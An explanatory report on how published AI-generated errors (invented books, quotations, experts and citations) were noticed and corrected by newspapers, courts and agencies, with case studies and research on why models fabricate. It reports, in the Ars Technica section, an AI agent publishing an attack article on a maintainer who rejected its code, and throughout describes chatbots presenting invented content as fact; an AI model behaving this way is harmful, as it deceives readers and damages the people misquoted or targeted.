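# How newsrooms, courts and government agencies found and corrected published AI errors

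## What counts as a published AI error, and how mistakes are normally corrected

A published AI error is a false statement that generative AI produced and that an institution released to the public or placed on an official record. Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces new text, images or audio in response to a request. Its output sometimes contains hallucinations, which are false content presented as fact, such as an invented quotation or a nonexistent study. Most hallucinations reach only the person who typed the request, but since 2023 newspapers have printed them, lawyers have filed them in court, and government agencies and scientific journals have released them under their own names.

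Published AI errors are useful to study because they can be traced. AI companies test their models before release, but some failures appear only later. Post-deployment oversight is the work of finding and fixing an AI system's failures once people are using it, and much of it happens out of public view. A false quotation in a newspaper, by contrast, has a date, usually a byline, and a detection route: who noticed the error, by what check, and how long after publication.

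### Why a language model invents sources

A language model, the type of program behind ChatGPT, starts by learning to predict the next word across a huge body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that none of this text is labelled true or false. The model becomes very good at anything that follows a pattern, such as spelling, so spelling mistakes disappear as models grow. Citations also follow a pattern, with surnames, initials, a year, a title in the right vocabulary, a journal and a volume number. But no pattern determines which four people wrote a particular paper in 2014. OpenAI compares such facts to a pet's birthday, which no one could work out from any number of pet photographs.

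When somebody asks for a source on a narrow topic, the model can easily reproduce the form of a citation, which it has learned, and fill it with whatever words are likely in each position. A hurried reader looks at the form, so the invented source passes for a real one. Quotations work the same way. The model can imitate a politician's opinions and habits of speech because they are patterns, but it can't work out from those patterns the exact words the politician used on a given day.

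Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) gave this argument a mathematical form in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They showed that, leaving aside small correction terms, the share of false statements a model produces when writing freely is at least twice its error rate when sorting valid statements from false ones in an evenly split set. Where there is no pattern to learn, the model can only guess when sorting, so it also produces false statements when writing. A related result for rare facts implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only this first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The paper also describes asking three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. They gave three different titles and placed the work at Carnegie Mellon in 2002, Harvard in 2005 and MIT in 2007. Each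 title sounds like a machine learning dissertation, but none of the titles or years was correct.

Developers can, and to some degree do, train a model afterwards to decline when it lacks an answer. OpenAI says standard tests hold this back because they give a point for a lucky guess and nothing for a blank. On one test of factual questions, its older o4-mini model declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong, so it ranks below the older model when only accuracy is counted.

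A model may be more likely to make an error when it recognises a name. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, Anthropic researchers found a circuit inside a model that makes it decline to answer by default and that switches off when the model recognises the subject. If the model recognises a name but has no relevant facts, it can answer anyway. That would help explain false statements about well-known people, though it is one of several mechanisms.

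Two tests looked at citations alone. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) had nine openly available models list computer science papers from memory, then checked 108,000 references field by field. When asked for fifteen references, every model got the authors right less than 14% of the time. Switching between eight citation styles made no measurable difference, which is consistent with layout being the easy part. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested ten commercial models and found that between 11.4% and 56.8% of their citations matched no entry in three scholarly databases. A web search for a sample of 75 unmatched works found that eight were real. Naser also asked the same questions without requesting references, and 3,030 answers contained no formal citations, so the models invented citations when asked for sources. Both tests ran without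 web search and used models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a current assistant with a search tool goes wrong.

### Four kinds of false content

An invented source is a case, study or book that does not exist, like the court rulings that ChatGPT produced and lawyers cited in the New York lawsuit *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. Anyone with the right catalogue can expose one in minutes. (The term "invented citation" is slightly wider, and takes in a reference whose details match no real work.)

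An invented quotation attributes words to a real person who did not say them. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of incidents kept by the trade publication Press Gazette, records that the New York Times printed an AI summary of Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him. Checking a quotation requires a recording, a transcript or the person quoted, because there is no catalogue of everything a person has said.

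A misdescribed source is real, but the text gets its details or content wrong. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes this error from fabrication. Misdescribed sources are common in laboratory tests. In the longest reference lists, the strongest model Chen and colleagues tested gave a correct title for about 40% of references but correct authors for only 13%, so at least about 27% paired a real title with the wrong authors. A text can also cite a real study for a finding the study does not contain. Searching for the title will not reveal this error, so someone has to read the study to notice it.

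The last type of error is the invented author or expert. In April 2026 the Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit news site, ran a column on the gig economy by a writer whose social media links were dead or nonexistent and whose portrait came from an AI image generator, Tobitt reports. An honest but careless writer can make any of the other errors, but a false identity usually requires someone who intends to deceive and uses AI to generate the text and portrait.

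### From draft to correction

Tobitt's account of the summer reading list that ran in the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer in May 2025 shows how an AI error was made, published and corrected. Marco Buscaglia, a freelance journalist, used an AI agent to compile the list, which included books that do not exist. He accepted responsibility for the draft, calling it "a really bad error on my part". He supplied the list to King Features, a company that sells ready-made sections to newspapers and whose policy forbids AI-written content. Editors at King Features and then at each newspaper were responsible for reviewing it, but the Sun-Times admitted that its editorial team had not reviewed the section before publication. By publishing the list, the newspaper became answerable to its readers for it, whoever had written it. After the fake titles came to light, the Sun-Times removed the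 section from its electronic edition, though it could not be removed from the printed copies, and King Features ended its relationship with Buscaglia.

Other institutions have the same stages with different people in them.

| Stage | News outlet | Court | Government | Journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | Reporter or outside contributor | Lawyer who signs a filing; judge who signs an order | Official or hired consultant | Authors |
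| Review | Commissioning editor | Supervising lawyer; the judge, for staff drafts | Office that ordered the report | Editor and peer reviewers |
| Publication | Editor in charge | The signing lawyer or judge | Head of the agency | Journal editor |
| Correction | Editor in charge | Judge | Agency | Journal editor |

The table has no row for detection because no one in these institutions normally has the task of checking a text again after publication. An error goes unnoticed until a reader, an opponent or a rival has a reason to look and finds it.

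### The ordinary means of correction

News outlets have the loosest rules. A correction changes the published text and carries a notice saying what was wrong. An editor's note explains a problem and may leave the text as it was. An outlet can also remove an article, or retract it by stating publicly that readers should no longer rely on any of it. A silent edit changes the text without telling readers. Notices vary widely in how much they explain. In late 2025 the Guardian and the Journal of the Law Society of Scotland both took down articles by the same freelance writer. The Guardian's notice cited "editorial standards reasons". The Journal's editor told readers that the quotations were likely to be fabricated, and apologised to them and to the people misquoted. Only the Journal's notice would alert someone who had already repeated a quotation to the problem. An error can also prompt a back-catalogue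 audit, which is a search of the author's or outlet's earlier work. One such audit led CNET to correct 41 of 77 AI-assisted stories in 2023.

Courts keep a docket, the official public list of filings and orders in a case. A lawyer who discovers a false citation can withdraw the filing or submit a corrected one, and the original normally stays on the docket. The judge may respond with a show-cause order, which requires the lawyer or party to explain why they should not be penalized. The remedies for mistakes in a court's own orders vary in strength. An amended order replaces the wording, often without changing the result. A judge can also withdraw an order, usually to issue another. Either the judge or a higher court can vacate an order, which cancels its legal effect.

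Government agencies mostly correct a report by posting a new version or withdrawing the old one. Some list the changes. Many reports are posted at a single web address, so a new file can replace the old one without any sign of the change, and an outsider's saved copy may be the only evidence of what the first version contained.

Journals have the most settled conventions. They publish a correction when the findings still hold despite the mistake and a retraction when they don't. A retracted paper usually stays online under a prominent label, because other papers cite it. Invented references don't fit this scheme well, because one nonexistent citation in a list of sixty may not affect the result but still gives readers a reason to wonder what else the authors failed to check.

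### Undisclosed AI use is a separate matter

Editors have applied the same remedies to articles in which nobody had pointed to a false statement. Three disputes from 2026 were about how the writer had produced the text.

In August the Financial Times published a column on US tariffs by Ricardo Hausmann, a Harvard economist, and readers complained in the comments that AI had written it. Three days after publication, according to Mediaite's *Financial Times Slaps Disclaimer on Harvard Professor’s Anti-Trump Article*, the newspaper disclosed in a note at the top that AI had condensed a longer draft before submission, and that its code prohibits AI in the writing process.

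Later that month the Wall Street Journal ran an op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller criticizing the US Treasury's bond market interventions. NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI* reports that when asked about the op-ed, he replied "of course I used AI". The Journal found no breach of its policies and added no notice, according to Nover (2026) in *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed*.

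The Sydney Morning Herald went furthest, retracting a piece by Cath Ellis, a senior academic at Western Sydney University, who had urged students not to outsource their thinking. ACS's *Academic defends AI written article* reports that the Guardian ran the piece through Pangram, an AI detector, which flagged it. Ellis had loaded 40,000 words of her own material into Microsoft's Copilot and built early drafts from its summaries. She maintained that she had written the article "with" AI and that AI had not written it. The paper's owner, Nine, bars using AI to write stories, a rule Ellis said she had not known about.

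Broadly similar conduct therefore led to a note in one case, no action in another and a retraction in a third. Paul Gigot, who runs the Journal's opinion pages, argued for letting outside contributors use AI in a column that Roush (2026) quotes at length in *Much ado about artificial intelligence*. Gigot forbids his own staff to let AI draft anything, but he argues that outside contributors are not professional writers, that readers want their expertise, and that many politicians and chief executives already employ speechwriters. In his view, what matters is whether the argument belongs to the person who signs it. He also doubts that disclosure would work, To Vima reports, since editors would have to question every contributor about how they had used a chatbot. Tofel (2026), in *Time for Some Ground Rules for AI and Writing*, makes a narrower objection to the Financial Times, finding it hard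 to see why writers may accept Microsoft Word's suggestions but may not use AI to shorten their own drafts.

Most editors who have spoken publicly take the strict view. Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab, a journalism research site, asked opinion editors at 24 US newspapers whether they would follow the Journal, and none of those who replied said yes, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense*. The Los Angeles Times accepts AI for research but not for text. USA Today allows it only for spelling and grammar checks. The reasoning, according to Tornoe (2026), in *AI-generated cartoons and columns expose why newsrooms need stronger standards and transparency*, is that a writer who hands over the writing also hands over the thinking. The comparison with speechwriters is still a difficulty for this view. Helen Jung of the Oregonian conceded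 that newspapers that print executives' ghostwritten columns would struggle to justify stopping ordinary contributors from polishing their prose with AI, though she would still refuse AI-generated drafts or arguments. *AI commentaries are an abomination* (2026) treats ghostwritten bylines as deceptive too.

Neither side disputes that a false statement needs correcting, and in practice false statements and undisclosed AI use are connected. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* used Pangram to flag about 9% of newly published newspaper articles as wholly or partly AI-generated. Of 100 flagged articles that the researchers read, five disclosed the use of AI. The AI-generated articles were 8.2 times more likely than human-written news to contain hallucinated claims. Undisclosed AI use is therefore a reason to check an article's facts, but an article that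 breaks a newsroom's AI rule can still be accurate.

### Admitted and inferred AI use

An AI detector estimates whether AI wrote a text but does not test whether the text is true. A reference checker comes closer to doing that. It is software that tests whether each cited work exists and matches the details given in the citation. Either tool can produce a false positive, which means it wrongly flags a sound item.

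Detector results are often the only evidence of AI use, and writers dispute them. In November 2026 readers circulated a Pangram result that rated over 70% of a New York Times essay by the psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert as probably AI-generated. Dupré (2026), in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*, got the same figure, and found that Pangram rated an essay Alpert wrote for the Times in 2012 as entirely human. Alpert denies using AI on any of his articles and says his style has changed. The difference between the two results suggests AI use but does not prove it.

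Albergotti (2026), in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, ran a month of guest columns from three leading US papers through the AI detector Pangram, which labelled 10 of 310 as at least 80% AI. Pangram puts its false positive rate at 0.01%, which would mean far less than one wrong flag in a batch that size, but the figure is the company's own and may not hold for every kind of writer. Even a correct flag doesn't show how much of the work the person did. One of the ten columns, by Dartmouth College provost Santiago Schnell, scored 100% AI. Schnell said that the thinking was his and that he had used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar. Druckenmiller, whose column got the same score, also denied that AI had written all of it.

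Invented sources are also hard to attribute to AI. A catalogue search can show that a book does not exist, but not that software invented it, and people were garbling references long before ChatGPT. In the cases that follow, "admitted" means that the writer or institution confirmed that AI was used. "Suspected" or "flagged" means that someone inferred it from a detector, the style or the type of mistake.

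## News errors noticed by readers, sources and other reporters

In the best-documented newsroom cases, someone outside the newsroom noticed the error. Some already knew the facts. A book blogger knew that certain novels did not exist, and a software engineer knew what he had written on his own blog. Others doubted a quotation and searched for it, which takes longer and depends on someone deciding to check.

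### The summer reading list

The reading list in the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer was part of "Heat Index", a 64-page supplement of summer features. The Inquirer ran it on 15 May 2025, according to *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list* (Bauder, 2025), and the Sun-Times ran it on 18 May. Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way* explains that the Sun-Times's circulation department bought the supplement from King Features to save money. The newsroom never saw it. Victor Lim, a spokesman for the paper's owner, Chicago Public Media, said in 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times Was Made by Magazine* that the company had not reviewed such inserts in the past. He said that because they came from a newspaper publisher, "we falsely made the assumption there would be an editorial process".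 The Inquirer's newsroom was not involved in the supplement either, and Bauder reported that it was unclear who at King Features was responsible for editing it. Marco Buscaglia, the freelancer who compiled the list, wrote in an email to the US public radio network NPR, carried by Connecticut Public (2025), that the Sun-Times trusts the content it buys to be accurate and that he had betrayed that trust.

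By Buscaglia's own count, more than half the books on the list were fake, though they were attributed to real authors. 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* reported that the list credited Andy Weir, who wrote *The Martian*, with *The Last Algorithm*, a thriller about a conscious AI, and Isabel Allende with *Tidewater*, a climate novel. Both descriptions suit the writers well enough to persuade readers who haven't kept up with their work. Min Jin Lee, who was credited with *Nightshade Market*, posted on X that she had not written it and would not be writing it.

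A book blogger known as Tina TBR was the first to notice that many of the titles were fake. She pointed this out in a post with a photograph of the list at dinnertime on Monday 19 May. Ragan reports that she posted on Instagram, while 404 Media, as quoted in Miller (2025), *Sun-Times in AI flap (Updated x2)*, reports that she posted on Threads. The Sun-Times missed her post. At 6:04 the next morning, one of her followers put the photograph on Bluesky, where it drew hundreds of comments. At 8:44 an executive emailed Melissa Bell, the head of Chicago Public Media, who thought the photograph was an AI-generated joke. The paper posted a holding statement at 9:19, and 404 Media published its story at 10:46.

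The Inquirer had printed the same list four days before Tina TBR's post, apparently without any public complaint. A Sun-Times reader who commented on Miller's post remembered reading the supplement on Sunday night and thinking that the prose sounded generic and AI-like. This reader had only an impression of the style and so nothing definite to report, whereas someone who follows Allende's work can identify a specific title as false.

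In its statement that Tuesday, the Sun-Times called the inaccurate content "unacceptable" and said it was equally unacceptable that the paper had not told readers the section came from outside its newsroom. It replaced the supplement in the electronic edition with a note and promised not to charge subscribers for the premium edition. On 29 May the newsroom reported further errors in the supplement, and Bell published an apology of about 2,430 words. She counted five human mistakes, including her own quick approval of the deal with King Features. The apology itself needed a correction because she had misstated which comics the paper buys from King Features.

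The fake books led reporters to check the rest of the supplement, where they found other fabrications. An article on hammocks quoted a "Dr. Jennifer Campos", professor of leisure studies at the University of Colorado, and cited her 2023 paper in the *Journal of Contemporary Ethnography*. 404 Media searched the journal and found nothing by her. The only Jennifer Campos on the university's website was a former student who works in advertising. eWeek reports that The Atlantic later found numerous fabricated quotations, experts and citations in the section, and that Buscaglia acknowledged using AI for his other articles there.

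Eddie Kristan, a reference librarian, told 404 Media that library users kept asking him for the invented titles over the summer, after the supplement had been removed.

### Ars Technica and Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular charting tool for the programming language Python. In February 2026 he turned down a code change from an account that appeared to belong to an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. The account then published an article attacking him by name, and Shambaugh wrote about the episode on his blog. On Friday 13 February the technology news site Ars Technica covered the story and attributed to the blog several sentences that Shambaugh had never written. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reproduces one of them, in which he supposedly warned that "the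 boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace".

Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter and one of two people on the byline, later explained how the sentences got in. Harrison Dupré, in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, and Tobitt both quote his account. He was working from bed with a fever, adding material from Shambaugh's blog post to an existing draft. He tried an experimental tool, built on Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code, that was supposed to extract word-for-word passages for his outline. The tool would not process the post because its description of harassment triggered a content restriction. Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why and ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words, which went into his outline notes as quotation. He did not check the notes against the blog before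 using them in the draft.

Edwards wanted verbatim text and picked a tool for that purpose. He introduced the error when he used a general chatbot to solve a different problem and kept some of its output.

Shambaugh suggested another cause in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. He noted that his site blocks AI programs from reading it, and guessed that a chatbot had failed to open the page and generated plausible quotations instead. The guess is probably wrong in this case, because Edwards says he pasted the text in himself, but a Danish newspaper had much the same failure three months later.

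Ars Technica had not contacted Shambaugh before publishing. He could tell at once that the quotations were false, but this was harder for anyone else. A reader of his blog wondered whether the quotations didn't match because he had edited the post after Ars quoted from it. He had not, but an outsider would have needed an archived copy to be sure. Some outsiders did notice the false quotations, including members of Ars Technica's own community, according to Aftermath.

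The site took the article down later that Friday, and its address led to an error page. By Sunday Ken Fisher, the editor-in-chief, had published a note acknowledging "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool" and calling them "a serious failure of our standards". He apologised to readers and to Shambaugh, and wrote that a review of recent work had turned up no other problems. Aftermath objected to the deletion, since news sites normally correct an inaccurate article and leave it up. Deleting the article stopped new readers from seeing the false quotations, but people who had already read it could no longer check which sentences to disregard.

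On 27 February the site told readers that it had finished its review, and it later revised its AI rule. Harrison Dupré confirmed that the site had dismissed Edwards, who had taken full responsibility for the error and said that his co-author had no role in it.

### The New York Times and Pierre Poilievre

A quotation is harder to disprove when the person quoted speaks in public constantly. On 14 April 2026 the New York Times reported that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had secured a majority government, helped by Conservative members of Parliament who had joined his Liberal party. The article quoted Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, as saying in a March speech that "these turncoats" should resign their seats that night and run in by-elections. The article also appeared in print, on page A7, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed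 to Pierre Poilievre*.

The writer was Matina Stevis-Gridneff, the paper's Canada bureau chief. A Times spokesperson told the Canadian magazine The Walrus that Stevis-Gridneff had used an AI tool to find Poilievre's most recent public remarks (Cyca, 2026, *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*). The tool supplied links to a video of a speech and what looked like quotations transcribed from it, but the published remark was a summary that the tool had presented as a transcript. A link to a video makes a transcript look well supported, and a reporter on deadline may see no need to watch the video. The spokesperson would not identify the tool.

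On 15 April a reader called Iris replied to Stevis-Gridneff's Bluesky post about the article. Iris had looked through Poilievre's March speeches without finding the words, and asked where they came from. The Times corrected the article on 1 May, 17 days after publication and 16 days after the question. The spokesperson put the delay down to Stevis-Gridneff not being a regular user of Bluesky, which implies that Iris's reply eventually led to the correction. Iris had asked only one reporter, whereas complaints about the Sun-Times and Ars Technica errors spread so widely within a day that editors could not miss them.

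The editors' note at the foot of the article described the remark as "an A.I.-generated summary of his views" that AI had turned into a quotation. The editors wrote that the reporter "should have checked the accuracy of what the A.I. tool returned". They added that Poilievre had not called the defectors turncoats in the April speech that the article now quoted (Willison, 2026). In that speech he argued that constituents should be able to petition to remove a member who switches parties, whereas in the invented quotation he demanded immediate resignations. Even a reader who remembered only the gist of the quotation would therefore have been misinformed about his position.

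The note is fairly informative because it gives readers the cause of the error and the correct words. Cyca's complaint is that the paper did not take the error seriously enough. She points out that Jayson Blair left the Times in disgrace in 2003 for inventing details in his reporting, and that publications quickly drop freelancers caught using AI, while the Times treated a bureau chief's invented quotation as a failure to check. Her point about freelancers is harder to answer than her comparison with Blair, which is inexact because Blair knew he was making things up, while Stevis-Gridneff, by the paper's account, believed she had a transcript.

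### Summaries that became quotations

In early March 2026, Dutch freelance journalist Menno van den Bos began to doubt Peter Vandermeersch's account of a special issue of the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) about the future of journalism. Vandermeersch was the "Journalism and Society fellow" at Mediahuis, the company that owns the Dutch newspaper NRC. He had previously been NRC's editor-in-chief and chief executive of Mediahuis's Irish arm. His account attributed quotations to eight people that van den Bos could not find in the issue or anywhere else, according to CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026). Van den Bos then checked Vandermeersch's newsletter and found unverifiable quotations in 15 of 53 posts, and NRC exposed Vandermeersch.

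The CJR article's writer was one of the eight. After Van den Bos enquired, the writer searched at length for any occasion when they might have said something about "immersive knowledge". Google's AI-generated search summary pointed to someone else's speech. Shambaugh had only one blog post to compare with the quotations, but people who regularly speak on panels and podcasts have no complete record of their remarks and may be able to say only that a quotation doesn't sound like them.

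Vandermeersch admitted that he had used ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's Gemini to summarise reports and had written from the summaries. He said he should have presented the words as paraphrases. CJR rejects this because the people he named had said nothing for him to paraphrase. Tobitt reports that he also admitted noticing AI-generated quotations in two of his articles in late 2025 and not correcting them. Readers didn't learn about the problem until a stranger checked. Mediahuis suspended him from the fellowship.

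The Danish newspaper Berlingske published a different kind of summary error in May 2026. A journalist used an AI tool to summarise expert comments from an earlier Berlingske article, but the tool never received the article and invented experts and quotations. A human assistant would have asked for the missing article, but a language model generates likely text, and the likeliest text to follow a request for a summary of expert comments is a set of expert comments. Berlingske removed a seven-paragraph section, corrected two quotations and suspended the journalist. Tom Jensen, the editor-in-chief, said the journalist had not processed the tool's output as the paper requires. Tobitt does not say who noticed the errors.

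In May 2025, Politiken, another Danish newspaper, published a fact box with false claims about an author's prizes and books. Someone had made the box with a general AI tool. Politiken has its own tool that builds fact boxes from the paper's archive, but Amalie Kestler, the editor-in-chief, told the trade publication Journalisten that it had not been involved. The correction attached to the article, however, wrongly linked the errors to tests of new tools based on the archive.

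### Recognising a chatbot's answer

In January 2025, the Dutch edition of Harper's Bazaar published an article on the five best Dutch books of 2024. Thomas Heerma van Voss, who had written one of them, thought the magazine had misdescribed his plot and the other books. He asked ChatGPT what his novel was about and got a description similar to the magazine's.

Anyone can run this test in a minute, but a match alone is weak evidence. A chatbot may answer differently the next time, and two accounts of a novel will resemble each other if both draw on the publisher's blurb. Matching errors would be stronger evidence, since two people rarely make the same mistake independently, and the novel's author is well placed to spot them. Harper's Bazaar took the article down, told Heerma van Voss that it had contained "some factual errors" and put up a corrected version, but did not answer his questions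 about AI. The magazine's publisher confirmed the use of AI only after the Dutch broadcaster NOS got in touch.

Readers can sometimes spot an error without knowing the subject, because the published text includes what looks like a chatbot's reply to the writer. On 13 May 2026 the Telegraph published an article about Donald Trump's dealings with Xi Jinping that included an offer of "two additional subheads" to maintain an "authoritative, broadsheet pace". In July the regional news brand Bristol Live ended a Facebook post with an offer to generate alternative headlines, and users pointed it out in the comments. Both outlets deleted the text. The Telegraph declined to comment, so its use of AI is an inference. A Marie Claire Australia article on a film of the *Odyssey* included a chatbot's remark about which phrase "lands more naturally". The magazine's publisher confirmed that the reporter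 had used AI to refine the wording and said that its policy allowed this.

Leftover text of this kind shows that nobody read the final version closely, but it is not a factual error, and the rest of the article may be accurate. It can still point to errors elsewhere in the text. A 2026 book by the British commentator Matt Goodwin appeared to contain made-up facts and quotations, and a few of its citations seemed to have ChatGPT in their web addresses, according to CJR.

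### Why ordinary editing misses invented quotations

Slower and more thorough editing might not have caught the errors of Edwards and Stevis-Gridneff, who were both working quickly. *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (Rosenbaum, 2026) reports that Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects truth, went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, and was still published with 26 quotations that failed later checking. The book attributed one quotation to the technology journalist Kara Swisher, who had never said it. Ben Mullin, a media reporter at the New York Times, emailed to ask for the source of another, attributed to an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. He then telephoned on 17 May, five days after the book came out, and the Times ran the story on its front page two days later.

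Rosenbaum had disclosed his use of AI in the acknowledgements. He used it to organise research, summarise documents and refine language. At first, he writes, its mistakes were easy to catch because they were dead web addresses, false DOIs (the permanent identification codes of academic papers) or quotations with no source. The mistakes that survived were ones that read cleanly. He also says that the AI "fixed" some quotations during editing. If so, checking a quotation when it first enters a manuscript is not enough, because an AI tool can change its wording later. Rosenbaum is defending his own book, so his account of the causes deserves some caution, but there is little reason to doubt the number of failed quotations, since it reflects badly on him.

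Editors look for problems they can see on the page, such as an unclear sentence, a doubtful claim or a missing source. A quotation made up by a language model usually has none of these. It is grammatical, on topic and consistent with the speaker's known opinions. Editors are also reluctant to change anything inside quotation marks, so they may check a smooth quotation less closely than the sentence that introduces it. In many newsrooms, the reporter is responsible for comparing quotations with the recording or document, and in these cases the reporter already believed the quotation was real.

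Tracing a picture to its original source may not reveal that it was altered. In May 2026 the Sun, the Daily Mail, the New York Post and several other papers reported that Thai police had caught a drug dealer by posing as a dance troupe in drag. The papers took their picture from the Facebook page of a police station in Thailand. Someone had used AI to add the costumes and a female dancer, and the station's page now identifies the image as AI.

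Reviewing AI text is also a different task from reviewing a colleague's draft. McClatchy, an American newspaper company, has a "Content Scaling Agent" that rewrites its reporters' stories for different audiences. In April 2026 the Sacramento Bee used it for an article about women who had accused the former congressman Eric Swalwell of sexual assault, and one sentence mixed up their accounts. The original story's reporters had reviewed the new version, as McClatchy requires, but missed the mistake. CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) suggests that the tool had given them the new job of looking for inaccuracies they would never have introduced themselves.

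### Errors with nobody to object

The Bee removed the sentence without publishing a correction. Greg Farmer, McClatchy's head of local news, said that journalists had confirmed the article was factual before publication, and that an editor later found it unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. CJR treats the sentence as an error and its removal as an apparent breach of the company's policy. The witnesses were in the best position to object, but an anonymous witness cannot easily complain in public about a misattributed statement without giving up her anonymity.

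An invented expert can't complain about an error. The imaginary professor of leisure studies was discovered only because the same supplement contained fake novels attributed to famous writers. If Buscaglia had checked only the books, the professor might still be in the Sun-Times's electronic edition.

Real people can't object to a false quotation if they never see it. The CJR writer learned of the false quotation because van den Bos got in touch. Others may see a false quotation but let it go because it roughly matches their opinions. Cyca writes that a source may not want to challenge one of the biggest newspapers in the world, and that freelancers may keep quiet because they hope to work there.

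Other reporters can fill part of this gap. Mullin questioned the quotation in Rosenbaum's book by asking for a citation, even though no DARPA researcher had come forward to dispute it. But reporters choose what to investigate, and a book about truth or a newsletter by a former newspaper executive makes a much better story than a column in a small local paper. The known cases therefore over-represent prominent authors and victims who have an audience of their own. They are probably also a small share of the total, because a false quotation usually goes undiscovered unless someone questions it.

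False quotations are harder to catch when the freelancer is invented, because the people quoted may be invented too and cannot object. Editors have exposed such writers mainly by asking who they are.

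## Invented writers and experts exposed by identity checks

Readers may not question an article by an invented writer, but to get paid, the person behind it must supply a name and bank details, and to get more work they must persuade other editors. Several publications learned at one of these points that they had published a writer who did not exist.

### Margaux Blanchard

In April 2025 someone using the name Margaux Blanchard began placing articles with British and American publications. Tobitt (2025) counted at least six that had run her work by August, in *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles*. Business Insider published two first-person essays, SFGate ran a feature on Disneyland fans, and the magazine Index on Censorship ran an article on journalists in Guatemala. In May Wired published her story about couples who marry inside online games such as Minecraft,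 and Mashable and Fast Company followed it up.

Wired had no concerns during editing, and Blanchard answered the editor's notes promptly. But in the days after publication, she could not give enough information for Wired's payments system and insisted on PayPal or a check. In *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’*, Tobitt quotes the magazine's account of what followed. A suspicious editor ran the story through two AI detectors, and both rated it as probably written by a human. The editor then looked more closely at the details, wrote to Blanchard again, and became convinced that AI had made the story up. After the head of research made further checks, Wired took the article down, two weeks after publishing it. The magazine admitted that the story had received neither the fact-check nor the senior edit that first-time contributors should generally get.

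The request to be paid through PayPal was weak evidence, since many honest freelancers like to be paid that way, but it led someone to reread the article with the possibility of fraud in mind.

Wired said in its notice only that the article did not meet its editorial standards, which gave other editors no reason to think the people in it were invented. In early August Blanchard pitched a story to Jacob Furedi, editor of Dispatch, a new publication for long-form reporting. The story was about Gravemont, a former mining town in Colorado that had supposedly become a secret training ground for death investigators. Furedi thought the pitch read like ChatGPT but was otherwise perfect for him. He could find nothing about Gravemont and asked how she had heard of it. She replied that the town "doesn't advertise itself" and that she had pieced the story together from public records requests and conversations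 with former trainees. When he asked to see the requests, she ignored the question but answered another about her fee (£500).

Gravemont does not exist. On 15 August Furedi accused her of fabricating stories, and she never replied. He also alerted Press Gazette, which tried to trace the people named in her published work. It found no sign of Jessica Hu, a Chicago wedding officiant said to have made her name on streaming platforms. Kayla Reed, a Disneyland content creator, was supposed to have over 100,000 followers, but the nearest match was a woman with 230 followers who had once posted about taking her children there. The failure to trace several people with public careers, in articles on unrelated subjects, is much harder to explain than one failed search for a private person, since many private people leave little trace online.

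Business Insider removed both essays two and a half hours after Press Gazette contacted it, and posted a note about its "standards". Index on Censorship was more open, saying that its article appeared to be AI-written. Naked Politics, a British site for young people, said its article included "likely false or unverifiable information from experts". Business Insider later removed dozens of essays under other names. According to a report excerpted on Slashdot, one contributor claimed to have two teenage daughters and a toddler in December 2024, and two sons aged eight and nine three months later.

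### The Local and Victoria Goldiee

Nicholas Hune-Brown, an editor at The Local, an online magazine in Toronto, carried out the most thorough check on a single freelancer. In late September 2025 he asked freelancers for pitches about health care privatization, and Victoria Goldiee sent a promising one. She had bylines in the Guardian and Architectural Digest and said she had already interviewed several people, including the Toronto physician Danielle Martin. The magazine decided to assign her the story, and Hune-Brown then began looking into her record.

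He wondered why Goldiee had done so much reporting with no guarantee of pay. Martin said she had never heard of Goldiee. Goldiee had also claimed to write for The Walrus, and when he asked for samples, she sent a link to one of its newsletters. The Walrus confirmed that she didn't write it.

Hune-Brown next emailed people quoted in Goldiee's published articles. A climate story had quoted Juliet Pinto as a professor of psychology at Pennsylvania State University. Pinto teaches communications there and had not spoken to any reporter about the research. An article in the design magazine Dwell, about what to put in the corners of a room, quoted ten prominent designers and architects. One of them, and representatives of two others, told him there had been no interview. Elaine Sutherland, a retired professor quoted in the Journal of the Law Society of Scotland, said she did not remember ever speaking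 to Goldiee, but that the quotation was "the sort of thing I might say". Joshua King, the Journal's editor, said he had missed the problem because the quotations were what he would have expected those people to say.

Sally Augustin, also quoted in Dwell, didn't remember an interview and could find no emails from Goldiee, but couldn't rule one out. She was content to leave the words in print because they sounded like her.

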